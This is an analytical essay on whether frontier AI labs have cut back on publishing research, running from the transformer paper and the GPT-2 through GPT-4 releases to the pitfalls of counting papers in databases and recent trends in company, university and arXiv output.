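# Declining research publication by frontier AI labs and what outsiders can still observe

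## How AI labs published research until 2023

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Companies seldom tell competitors how their best products work, but for most of the 2010s corporate AI researchers described new methods in papers that anyone, including rivals, could read and reuse. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, reported that this was changing, with top firms asking employees to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Judging how far output actually fell is harder, and requires some knowledge of what the labs used to publish and how papers become public.

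Much of the early openness came from hiring. The people who understood neural networks worked in universities, where careers depend on published papers. Technology companies recruited them with higher pay and, according to Albergotti, a promise that they could keep publishing. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, went furthest. A former employee told Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, that the company "bought academia". In 2022 DeepMind still produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to the search startup Zeta Alpha.

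OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015), covering the launch, noted that existing corporate labs also shared much of their work through papers, though commercial interests ultimately guided it. A few years later, with a staff of 60, OpenAI still described itself as publishing at the top machine learning conferences and releasing its software tools for free.

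### The path of a paper

A paper by company researchers starts with internal approval. Managers, and often lawyers, read the draft for trade secrets and patentable inventions, then let it go, ask for changes or stop it. (They can also impose an embargo, a fixed delay before release, as Google DeepMind reportedly came to do with some papers.)

Once a paper is approved, its authors usually post a preprint, a public version that appears before peer review or without it. Most machine learning preprints go on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and in proper form but do not test its claims. Peer review is meant to test them. Experts from outside the author team read the paper, criticise it and recommend whether to accept it. Journals run this process in many sciences, but in machine learning the large annual conferences do, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and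 ICLR. A decision takes months, and by then much of the field may have read the preprint and started building on it.

Databases such as Google Scholar and OpenAlex then index the paper. They store its title, date, authors, the employers or universities those authors list, and its references. They also count how many later papers cite it, meaning that they include it in their reference lists.

Outsiders can follow every stage of the publication process except internal approval. If a manager blocks a paper, no preprint or database entry appears, so outsiders cannot tell whether the paper was blocked or never written.

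### Knowledge spillovers

Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one organisation produces knowledge and another uses it without paying its full value. Spillovers are common because an idea, unlike a machine, does not wear out with use, and its owner still has it when others use it too. Spillovers help the economy because many firms gain from research that one firm funded, but they are less good for the firm that funded it. If a firm expects its rivals to get most of the benefit, it has a reason to do less research or to hide it.

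Knowledge spillovers are hard to measure because no money changes hands. Economists instead use records such as co-authorship and citations. If people from two organisations write a paper together, they presumably worked together and learned from each other. A citation has a date and a direction, and it shows that the later authors knew of the earlier work. Databases already record both for millions of papers.

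Citations and affiliations are both imperfect evidence of who learned from whom and who worked together. Authors cite papers they have barely read, and they learn things from new colleagues that they never cite. Google's 2017 transformer paper lists Aidan Gomez under the University of Toronto, so a program that reads affiliations would record a link between the company and the university. But a footnote explains that Gomez did the work while at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

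### The transformer paper

That paper is the standard example of a spillover in AI. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, were trying to improve machine translation. The leading systems of the time read a sentence in order, and each step had to wait for the one before, which made it hard to spread the training of one example over many processors at once. The eight authors dropped the sequential part and kept a component called attention, which lets a model compare every word in a sentence with every other word directly. They named the resulting design the transformer. Its core is a single line:

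$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each word has three lists of numbers: a query (a row of *Q*), a key (a row of *K*) and a value (a row of *V*). The model multiplies each query with all the keys to score how much each word matters to it, then divides the scores by the square root of *d_k*, the length of a key. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the output for the word is the weighted average of the values. "Attention Is All You Need" suggests that without the division, the scores for long keys would grow so large that training would stall, and explains why in a footnote.

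Besides the formula for attention, "Attention Is All You Need" gave the number of layers (six each in the encoder and decoder), their width, the two public datasets used for training and the full learning rate schedule. Training took three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The paper also reported variants that did worse, such as a design with one attention head instead of eight, which scored 0.9 points lower on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality. Vaswani and colleagues put their code online as well. A competent team could rebuild the system from this information, and many did.

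One of those teams was at OpenAI. GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, and every model in the series uses the 2017 design. By late 2023 OpenAI was on track for more than $1 billion in revenue that year from its language models, according to Smith, while Google had merged its two main AI labs to catch up. Google also profited from the transformer, in its language model BERT and much else, but a large share of the early commercial reward went to OpenAI, which had learned the architecture from published research.

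Knowledge about the transformer spread from Google through people as well as through the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". All eight authors eventually left the company, and researchers who leave take with them a good deal of knowledge that no paper contains. Measuring the spread by counting citations would attribute all of it to the paper.

### GPT-2: the method in public, the model in stages

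In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It did not mention competition as a reason. OpenAI also expected to share more safety, policy and standards research.

The first test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Anyone who has their final values, called the model's weights, can run the model without asking its developer. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withhold the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It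 feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest, and studied the effects between releases. It called this staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the timetable. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's original post listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million.) During those nine months, four universities and institutes studied the models under agreements with the company. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest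 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

It also found no strong evidence of misuse, but the monitoring covered public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues conceded that governments and sophisticated criminals would be hard to spot. Opinion outside OpenAI was split from the start. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, described the decision as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, defended the decision and argued that weighing a model's likely misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do AI research.

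OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper on time but held back the model and the materials used to build it. Students at Brown University and the Technical University of Munich soon replicated the model independently. The Brown group published its version, while the Munich student had planned to publish but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Because the method was public, withholding the weights could do little more than delay others. Solaiman and colleagues themselves said roughly this, writing that motivated actors could reproduce the result whatever OpenAI chose to release.

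### GPT-3: closed weights, open recipe

GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI never released its weights, but it did publish details of how it trained the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gave the size (175 billion parameters), layer count, width, batch size and learning rate of GPT-3, and the same figures for seven smaller models. It also listed the five sources of training text and the share of each. The paper disclosed that a bug in a filter had left some test questions in the training data, and that the team could not afford to train the model again.

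In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its models through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on the company's computers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the models themselves: sales would help pay for its research, few organisations other than big companies could run models that large, and it could cut off customers who misused the API but could not recall weights after releasing them. In a later submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) repeated the reasons about money and misuse but left out the one about who could run the models.

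OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, but Brown and colleagues published tables of the model's hyperparameters and training datasets. Histories of the period tend to blur this distinction. For example, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) dates secrecy about training procedures from GPT-3 onwards, which is too early for training procedures but correct for weights. GPT-3 introduced a commercial reason for keeping a model closed, alongside the older worry about misuse.

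### GPT-4: the recipe closes

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped explaining in detail how it built its models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a technical report, a developer's description of its own model, usually published without peer review. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text and then tuned with human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture (including model size), hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method.

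| | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Brown and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 65 million and 213 million parameters | 175 billion parameters, plus seven smaller models | Withheld |
| Training data | Two named public datasets | Five sources, with token counts and shares | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Computing power | Eight processors, 3.5 days for the larger model | Charted, with the method in an appendix | Withheld |
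| Authors | Eight, with a note on who did what | 31 | "OpenAI (2023)", with contributions listed at the end |

The GPT-4 technical report did include dozens of pages of exam and benchmark results, and it came with a system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI also described a method that other developers would have liked to copy. It trained small models, fitted a curve of the form $L(C)=aC^{b}+c$ to their error *L* as a function of computing power *C*, and used the curve to accurately predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis of the chart showing this result so that GPT-4 sits at 1, so readers can't tell how much computing power GPT-4 took.

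OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not say which mattered more. It said it planned to share more technical detail with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these two considerations against the scientific value of openness. In an interview published in Fortune the same week (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says…*), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was primarily about competition. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models were capable enough to do serious harm. By contrast, OpenAI's Charter, published five years earlier, gave only safety and security as reasons for expecting to publish less.

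OpenAI continued to cite other people's work. The GPT-4 Technical Report cites the 2017 transformer paper for the model's basic design and compares GPT-4's scores with those of PaLM and Chinchilla, language models that Google and DeepMind had described in their own papers. Google researchers could cite GPT-4's test results, but not the details of its architecture or training method, because OpenAI had not published them.

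## What counts as a publication, and how papers are counted

Anyone measuring whether labs publish less has to decide first which documents to count. A database of papers counts the GPT-4 Technical Report and "Attention Is All You Need" as one item each, though only "Attention Is All You Need" gives a reader enough detail to build the system.

### Five tests

A traditional scientific paper has five features that documents from AI labs often have only in part:

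- It names its authors.
- It has a stable date, and later changes are visible.
- It describes the method well enough for a competent outsider to reproduce the result.
- People outside the organisation reviewed it.
- A bibliographic database holds a record of it.

A document can pass any of these tests and fail the rest.

Authors' names matter for more than credit. Pennock (2024), in the magazine *American Scientist*, argues that an author's main job is to vouch for a paper as a fair account of the evidence, and that writing it is secondary. If a document has no names on it, readers with doubts don't know whom to ask, and researchers who study how knowledge spreads can't see who worked with whom. Dates matter because claims about who learned from whom depend on the order of events. arXiv keeps every version of a preprint with its date, whereas a company can edit a web page without changing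 the date shown.

The method test matters most for knowledge spillovers, because a rival can learn little from a result it cannot reconstruct. A database record has nothing to do with quality, but most statistics leave out documents without one.

### Four kinds of document

A conference paper normally passes all five tests, though there can be some doubt about the method. The GPT-3 paper, for example, appeared at NeurIPS and described most of its method, but few readers could afford the computing power to carry it out.

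The GPT-4 report is harder to classify. It has a date and an arXiv entry, so a count of preprints includes it, but it lists only a company as its author, did not go through conference-style review and does not describe the training method.

Articles that exist only on a lab's website have nearly the opposite profile. Many are about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Anthropic's *Research* index page lists 35 posts from the company's interpretability team and 50 from its alignment team. A web article can name its authors and describe its method at greater length than a conference would allow, but it can be published without outside review, and databases built from journals, conferences and preprint archives tend to miss it. It may also meet the method test only in part, because if the model's weights are private, outsiders can try the same technique on an open model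 but cannot repeat the original experiment.

Company research posts are the loosest category. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) lists a team, "Science", where a paper would list its authors. The post is dated 17 November 2026, but the page's metadata records a modification on the evening of the 18th. That change may have corrected a typo or an argument, and readers can't tell which from the date at the top.

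| Document | Named authors | Stable date | Reproducible method | Outside review | Database record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Web-only interpretability article | Usually | Editable | Technique yes, private model no | Optional | Often missing |
| Technical report without training details | Company, sometimes with a staff list | Yes, on arXiv | No | Rarely | Yes, on arXiv |
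| Company research post | Often only a team | Editable | Varies | Optional | Often missing |

### What databases miss

A publication database can omit a company entirely. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They began with OpenAlex and searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". They report in a footnote that OpenAlex "does not contain any papers from Anthropic".

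That is odd, because Strauss and colleagues say OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, and they cite several Anthropic preprints from arXiv. OpenAlex probably held the papers but had not listed them under Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues searched by institutional identifier, a code that the database attaches to an author's employer, so they would have missed any preprint without the code. Their appendix also makes a weaker claim than the footnote, describing the publications of both Anthropic and OpenAI as sometimes "sparse" in OpenAlex.

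Anthropic's count of zero reflects OpenAlex as it stood in early 2025, so anyone repeating the count should search again before relying on it. If OpenAlex later attached Anthropic's name to the company's old preprints, the count would rise even if Anthropic had published nothing new.

Strauss and colleagues collected papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They left out system cards, product promotions and posts that only repeated a paper. After they adjusted for outside co-authors, Anthropic's total was 62 papers and OpenAI's was 64.

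This repair made the comparison between companies less even. Strauss and colleagues treated everything in the Anthropic and OpenAI collections as generative AI research, but counted a paper from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta only if it was in OpenAlex and contained one of the search terms. They did not collect from Meta's website, and they warn that the sample probably understates the companies' impact as a result. Because the counting rules differed, the matching totals of 64 for Meta and OpenAI do not show that the two companies published equally.

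A count can miss even a well-known conference paper. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to be missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. They had only OpenAI's web post about the work, which has a different title and no citation count. Their total for OpenAI was 17,709 citations, and the paper's roughly 13,000 would have raised it by almost three-quarters.

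Counting safety research separately requires further judgement. Strauss and colleagues first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a long list, including "safety", "bias", "testing" and "evaluation". About half the dataset remained, since almost every machine learning paper includes some kind of evaluation. An OpenAI language model then checked each remaining paper and rejected around two-thirds, leaving 1,178. A stricter or looser prompt would presumably have left a different number. For 92 papers in the final dataset, the researchers had no abstract, so the model had little more than a title to classify.

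### Whole and fractional counting

Suppose four people write a paper and two of them work at OpenAI. Whole counting gives OpenAI 1 paper, because at least one author works there. Fractional counting gives it 0.5, because half the authors do. Citations follow the same rule, so if the paper is cited 200 times, OpenAI gets 200 citations under whole counting and 100 under fractional counting.

For an institution *i*, the fractional total is

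$$F_i=\sum_p \frac{a_{ip}}{A_p}$$

where $a_{ip}$ is the number of authors of paper *p* who work at *i*, and $A_p$ is the number of all its authors. A whole count adds 1 for every paper on which $a_{ip}$ is above zero.

If the other two authors are at Stanford, whole counting credits each institution with one paper, so adding up the institutions' totals counts the paper twice. Fractional shares always add up to the true number, but they assume that all authors contributed equally, which is rarely true of a paper with forty authors. Fractional counting also requires a rule for people with two employers. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution, preferring one of the eleven they were tracking, so a professor who also worked at a tracked lab could count for either.

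The counting method can change a comparison. With whole counting, Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers from the companies and 795 from the universities. With fractional counting, the figures are 255 and 438. The companies' share of the combined total rises from 33% to 37% because the university papers had relatively more co-authors from elsewhere.

(The overall totals need care. One table puts the companies' fractional output at 1,527 papers and another at 1,272, and both have the label of all generative AI research. The difference is 255, exactly the number of safety papers, so the lower figure apparently leaves them out.)

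A lab's whole count can fall while its fractional count rises. For example, a lab might release ten papers one year, each with half its authors from universities, and six the next, all written in-house. Its whole count would fall from 10 to 6, but its fractional count would rise from 5 to 6 because the lab wrote a larger share of each paper. A study of declining publication needs both counts, particularly if the labs are also working less with outsiders.

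### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and other files. The manuscripts presented an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

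OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, about eleven times the 64 papers that Strauss and colleagues credited to it for a period of more than five years. Grouping the manuscripts by problem instead gives a count of 372. A program that gathers items from OpenAI's website might find just one, the announcement, which the company files under "Publication". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, which reduced the total to 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended.

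The number also depends on what the company chooses to release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results, which the company called a selection. In May the company had shared one result, a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. A chart of these releases would show steep growth, partly because the models improved and partly because OpenAI decided to post hundreds of results at once.

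The manuscripts' dates are fairly well documented. GitHub preserves earlier versions of a file, and OpenAI set out procedures for revising and citing the papers and recorded the three withdrawals in a public history. Some ambiguity remains because the folder of one withdrawn manuscript has 18 September in its name, nearly three weeks before the release on 6 October. The release date is the better measure of when other mathematicians could have learned of the result.

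OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study with advice on how to release the results, which is different from having referees read the papers. OpenAI also supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and this tests correctness more strictly than most peer review does.

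But Lean does not check whether a paper credits earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that outside experts objected to the citations in a paper OpenAI had released that summer. The company replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates. Such objections matter for a study that traces knowledge through citations, because a proof can be valid and still leave no record of whose ideas it used.

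The manuscripts can pass the method test as mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without access to the model, but they fail it as AI research, because OpenAI's announcement contains nothing about the model's architecture, training data or training method. OpenAI did publish ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the problems it had attempted and an estimate of the computing used (the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking). A rival lab can learn from this that such results are possible and roughly how much computing they take, but very little about how to build the model.

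Capability research means work that makes models more capable or cheaper, and hardly any of these 722 documents would qualify just because an AI produced them. They belong in a separate column, as mathematics. Otherwise, OpenAI would appear to have become far more open about AI when it released these hundreds of results, even though it kept the design of the model that produced them private.

### Companies and models as authors

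OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Anthropic did so in December 2026 for the paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof separately, and three proof checkers accepted it. The paper was still under review at a journal when it passed this outside check.

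Many scientists object to listing an AI model as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in a rule quoted by the blog post *assisted authorship*, forbids it because a tool cannot answer for the work's accuracy and originality. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves credit for humans. Pennock doubts that an AI system can yet take responsibility in the ethical sense. A company named as the author comes closer to meeting that standard because it can answer for errors and correct them, but readers still don't learn which employees checked the work.

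Both practices distort counts that depend on authors. When "OpenAI" is the only author, the paper counts as 1 under both whole and fractional counting. Under fractional counting, a paper that two OpenAI researchers spend a year writing with two academics counts as 0.5, half as much as a manuscript that a model produced from one prompt. Company signatures also remove the individual names that analysts use to track researchers between employers.

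When Claude is the author of a paper, the count depends on how the database records affiliation, because a model has no employer in the usual sense. The paper counts fully toward Anthropic's total if an analyst lists Anthropic as Claude's affiliation, and not at all if the field is left empty.

Papers with both lab and university authors are even harder to count. In February 2026, four theoretical physicists posted a paper on arXiv with Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which they had used extensively. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett discuss the case as a supposed first for AI authorship in *What does generative AI mean for science?* Under fractional counting, OpenAI gets credit for a fifth of the paper because Weil is one of its five authors. His name also creates a co-authorship link between OpenAI and each physicist's university, and a program that reads only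 the author list would score that link the same as a year of shared work between two research teams.

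## Whether published output has fallen

Output fell between 2023 and 2024 in the 9,439 generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected. Leaving aside Meta, whose figures look unreliable, Google DeepMind had the largest drop, both in number of papers and as a proportion of earlier output. Other counts cover more papers or later years, but they combine companies or years, so much of the case for a decline depends on whether DeepMind's drop is real.

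The size of the fall is hard to state because Strauss and colleagues give the yearly figures only as a chart, with a different scale for each institution. Under fractional counting, they credit Google DeepMind with 969 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 (about 185 a year) and Microsoft with 369. OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about a dozen a year each, so a difference of only four papers would look like a swing of a third. The Google DeepMind figure combines papers listed under "Google" with those listed under "DeepMind", so part of the fall could have happened in Google's other research groups.

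Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in *IEEE Access* in 2026, with the same totals and the same end date of March 2025.

By the fractional count, safety and reliability research made up about 16% of the companies' papers, so this steep fall in the total must come largely from other papers. Those are not all capability research, because the count includes any paper whose title or abstract mentions a language model, even one that only uses a chatbot to sort hospital records.

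### Universities fell too

Strauss and colleagues saw notable declines at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, as well as at Google DeepMind. Something other than secrecy must have lowered at least some of these counts, because nobody supposes that Carnegie Mellon began withholding its research in 2024.

Two other datasets make a real fall at the universities hard to believe. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted preprints in arXiv's artificial intelligence category by the authors' employers. The number of papers with only academic authors rose 54%, from 9,784 in 2023 to 15,027 in 2024. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) rose from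 10% of accepted papers at eight machine learning and language conferences in 2023 to 35% in 2024. It is much more likely that the 2024 data showing that fall were incomplete than that three of the leading American AI universities wrote less about language models while the subject was growing so quickly elsewhere.

A lag in publication data is one likely cause. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns of this lag in its *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, a dataset on companies' AI activity. Strauss and colleagues finished collecting data in the spring of 2025, when many of the 2024 papers were only a few months old and OpenAlex may not yet have added them or recorded their authors' employers.

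The keyword search could also have contributed, since it would miss an abstract that described its subject only as a "multimodal model" or an "agent". This is probably the smaller effect, though, because Hao and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and their count rose sharply.

The list of institutions with declining output is also consistent with a database problem. The counts for all five come from OpenAlex, whereas Strauss and colleagues took OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers largely from the companies' own websites and report no notable decline at either. This evidence is imperfect, because Stanford, MIT and New York University are also in OpenAlex but are not on the list.

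### Separating a lab effect from an artefact

The universities are useful here because they suffer from the same database problems but have no commercial reason to keep quiet. The number of a lab's papers that turn up in a dataset in a given year is

$$C = R \times p \times d$$

where *R* is the number of pieces of research the lab finished, *p* is its publication propensity (the probability that it releases a finished piece as a paper), and *d* is the fraction of released papers that the database and the keyword search catch. A fall in *C* can come from any of the three. Only a fall in *p* means that the lab has become more secretive.

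Let $g_L$ be the lab's count for 2024 divided by its count for 2023, and $g_U$ the same ratio for the universities. If *d* changed by the same factor for both, that factor cancels out of $g_L/g_U$, and the result is the change in the lab's true output relative to the universities'.

For example, suppose a lab's count drops from 200 papers to 100 and the universities' count drops from 1,000 to 800. Then $g_L$ is 0.5, $g_U$ is 0.8 and the ratio is 0.625, so the lab's output fell by 37.5% relative to theirs. Suppose also that the universities actually published 50% more in 2024 than the year before. For their count to fall by a fifth, the fraction of papers the dataset caught must have fallen to 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, of the previous year's fraction. Applying the same correction to the lab's count gives 0.5/0.53, or about 0.94, so the lab would have published only about 6% less than the year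 before, even though its count halved.

The first half of this calculation can be roughly done for Google DeepMind. Its recorded output fell by a larger proportion than that of any university in the sample, so its ratio is below one and its output did fall relative to theirs. It is less clear whether its true output fell at all, because that depends on how badly the dataset undercounted 2024 publications.

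The method also assumes that *d* changed equally for everyone, which may not be true for Google DeepMind. DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023 and took its present name. Authors then began to list a new employer, and a database that matches employers by name might have been slow to connect it to the right code. That would produce a steep apparent fall at one company just after the merger, even if its output had not changed. For OpenAI and Anthropic the comparison does not work, because a delay in OpenAlex affects the universities but has little effect on papers collected from a website.

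Repeating the OpenAlex search would be an easy test. The papers from 2024 are now about two years old, so most of the late entries should have arrived. If the universities' counts for 2024 have risen a lot and Google DeepMind's has not, the case for a real fall becomes much stronger. A second test would use the employers printed on the papers instead of a database of affiliations. Hao and colleagues extracted the year and the senior author's affiliation from each conference paper, so their data could supply yearly figures for Google, Microsoft and Meta, although they report the institutions' totals only for 2022 to 2024 combined.

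### Meta's missing papers

Those combined totals help in assessing Meta's output. Strauss and colleagues credit Meta with 64 papers and Stanford with 828. In the ranking by Hao and colleagues, Google and Microsoft have the most papers on foundation models, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and then Stanford. The two studies count differently (Hao and colleagues credit the whole paper to the senior author's institution), but the choice between whole and fractional counting cannot explain why Meta ranks above Stanford in one study and has a thirteenth of its output in the other.

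The omission of Meta's website is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Meta's conference papers and preprints should have been in OpenAlex anyway. OpenAlex probably had many of them but had not linked them to Meta's identifying code, as seems to have happened with Anthropic. Either way, the apparent trend at Meta is weak evidence of a change in how much it published.

### Companies' share of conference papers

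Conference proceedings have a fixed date and a complete list of papers, so delays are much less of a problem. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a Google language model to classify 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Among the experimental papers, the share with at least one company author peaked sometime between 2018 and 2021 and has declined since.

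Coakley and colleagues go on to write that the number of industry papers has declined, but their chart shows a percentage. The conferences were growing very fast, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. If companies had a hand in 30% of 6,000 papers one year and 25% of 12,000 a few years later, their papers would have increased from 1,800 to 3,000 while their share went down. (These figures are made up, except that 12,000 is about the size of the conferences in 2024.)

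The secrecy that followed ChatGPT also does not easily explain the decline, because the peak came in 2021 at the latest, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and well before the GPT-4 report. Academic research was expanding throughout, which alone would reduce the companies' share.

Coakley and colleagues also checked whether each paper gave seven kinds of information that help others reproduce it, such as code, data and hardware. From 2018 onwards, company papers usually did better than purely academic ones, although over the whole decade the difference was small enough to be chance. One possible explanation they give is that companies now submit essentially academic research, along with code that no longer gives them an edge. If so, a count of conference papers understates the change, because the missing papers are the ones rivals would most have wanted to read.

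*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) reports an earlier decline in the share of conference papers with company funding. The study covered about 49,800 papers from ten conferences and identified company funding using the Scopus database, which takes its funding information mainly from acknowledgements. That share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that large technology companies may be publishing more through their own channels and less at conferences.

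This is weak evidence about frontier labs. Company researchers seldom list their employer as a funder, so the measure captures company funding of academics better than it captures the company's own work. The data also stop in 2022, before the period in question, and leave out NeurIPS, which was not available in the version of Scopus used.

Company rankings don't show whether output has fallen either, because a lab can publish much less than it used to and still publish more than anyone else. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an analysis of corporate research, put Google and Microsoft first in total publications from 2010 to 2023, and Hao and colleagues ranked the same two companies highest for 2022 to 2024. Rankings also depend heavily on the sample. In *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of conference papers, Microsoft Research Asia has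 612 papers, Alibaba 544, Meta 98 and Google 57.

(The ranking by Hao and colleagues comes with a small puzzle. Their institutional totals are 4,851 papers for universities, 1,425 for companies and 239 for others, which makes 6,515, though they found only 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models. The difference is close to the 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR submissions that they collected for comparison, so the institutional totals probably include those.)

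### Company preprints on arXiv

The most recent data come from preprints and show company research growing. Maganur and Kejriwal covered 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to label each paper as academic, industry or mixed (with authors from both). The last column below is calculated from their counts and leaves out papers they could not classify.

| Year | Company authors only | Company and academic authors | Share of classified papers with a company author |
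|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 729 | 2,528 | 38% |
| 2022 | 822 | 3,186 | 39% |
| 2023 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 37% |
| 2024 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 36% |
| 2025 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 35% |

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of papers with a company author rose by 72%, from 5,842 to 10,035, but their share of the classified papers fell by two percentage points. Papers written entirely inside companies kept more of their share than those written with academics, so the choice between whole and fractional counting affects the measured change in company share.

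These shares leave out the papers that Maganur and Kejriwal could not classify, which in 2025 were 16,462 of 44,832, or 37%. To estimate what the unclassified papers were, they read 50 from each year and scaled up the result. With this correction, the number of company-only papers rose 105% between 2023 and 2024, instead of 56%. The uncorrected figures are safer, though, because the growth rates imply that the difference depends on finding three company papers among the 50 from 2023 and seven among the 50 from 2024.

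A bigger problem is that "industry" here means every company with a researcher who posts to arXiv, from Google to a four-person start-up. If Google DeepMind's average of 185 papers a year fell by half, the 2024 total of 8,314 papers would change by only about 1%. So the arXiv data contradict any claim that companies in general have stopped publishing AI research, but are compatible with a severe cut at one or two frontier labs.

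### Safety research

Safety papers seem to have increased. Strauss and colleagues found a "notable acceleration" in company papers on two subjects, alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing and evaluation, even as total output in their data fell. If their database is missing papers from 2024, the real increase was, if anything, larger.

It is unclear how much of the growth concerns safety, and some of it might equally count as capability research. The testing and evaluation category includes performance benchmarks, which measure how capable a model is, and the definition of alignment includes making models "functional" and "helpful". Alignment also covers training models on human feedback, one of the main techniques that turned language models into products people would pay for.

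The growth was also uneven. Company research on ethics and bias became less prominent, and some risks of models already in use received almost no attention. Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of 8 company papers on misinformation over the whole period, compared with 53 from the universities. Their chart of safety topics by year combines all five companies, so it doesn't show whether the increase came from Google DeepMind or mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

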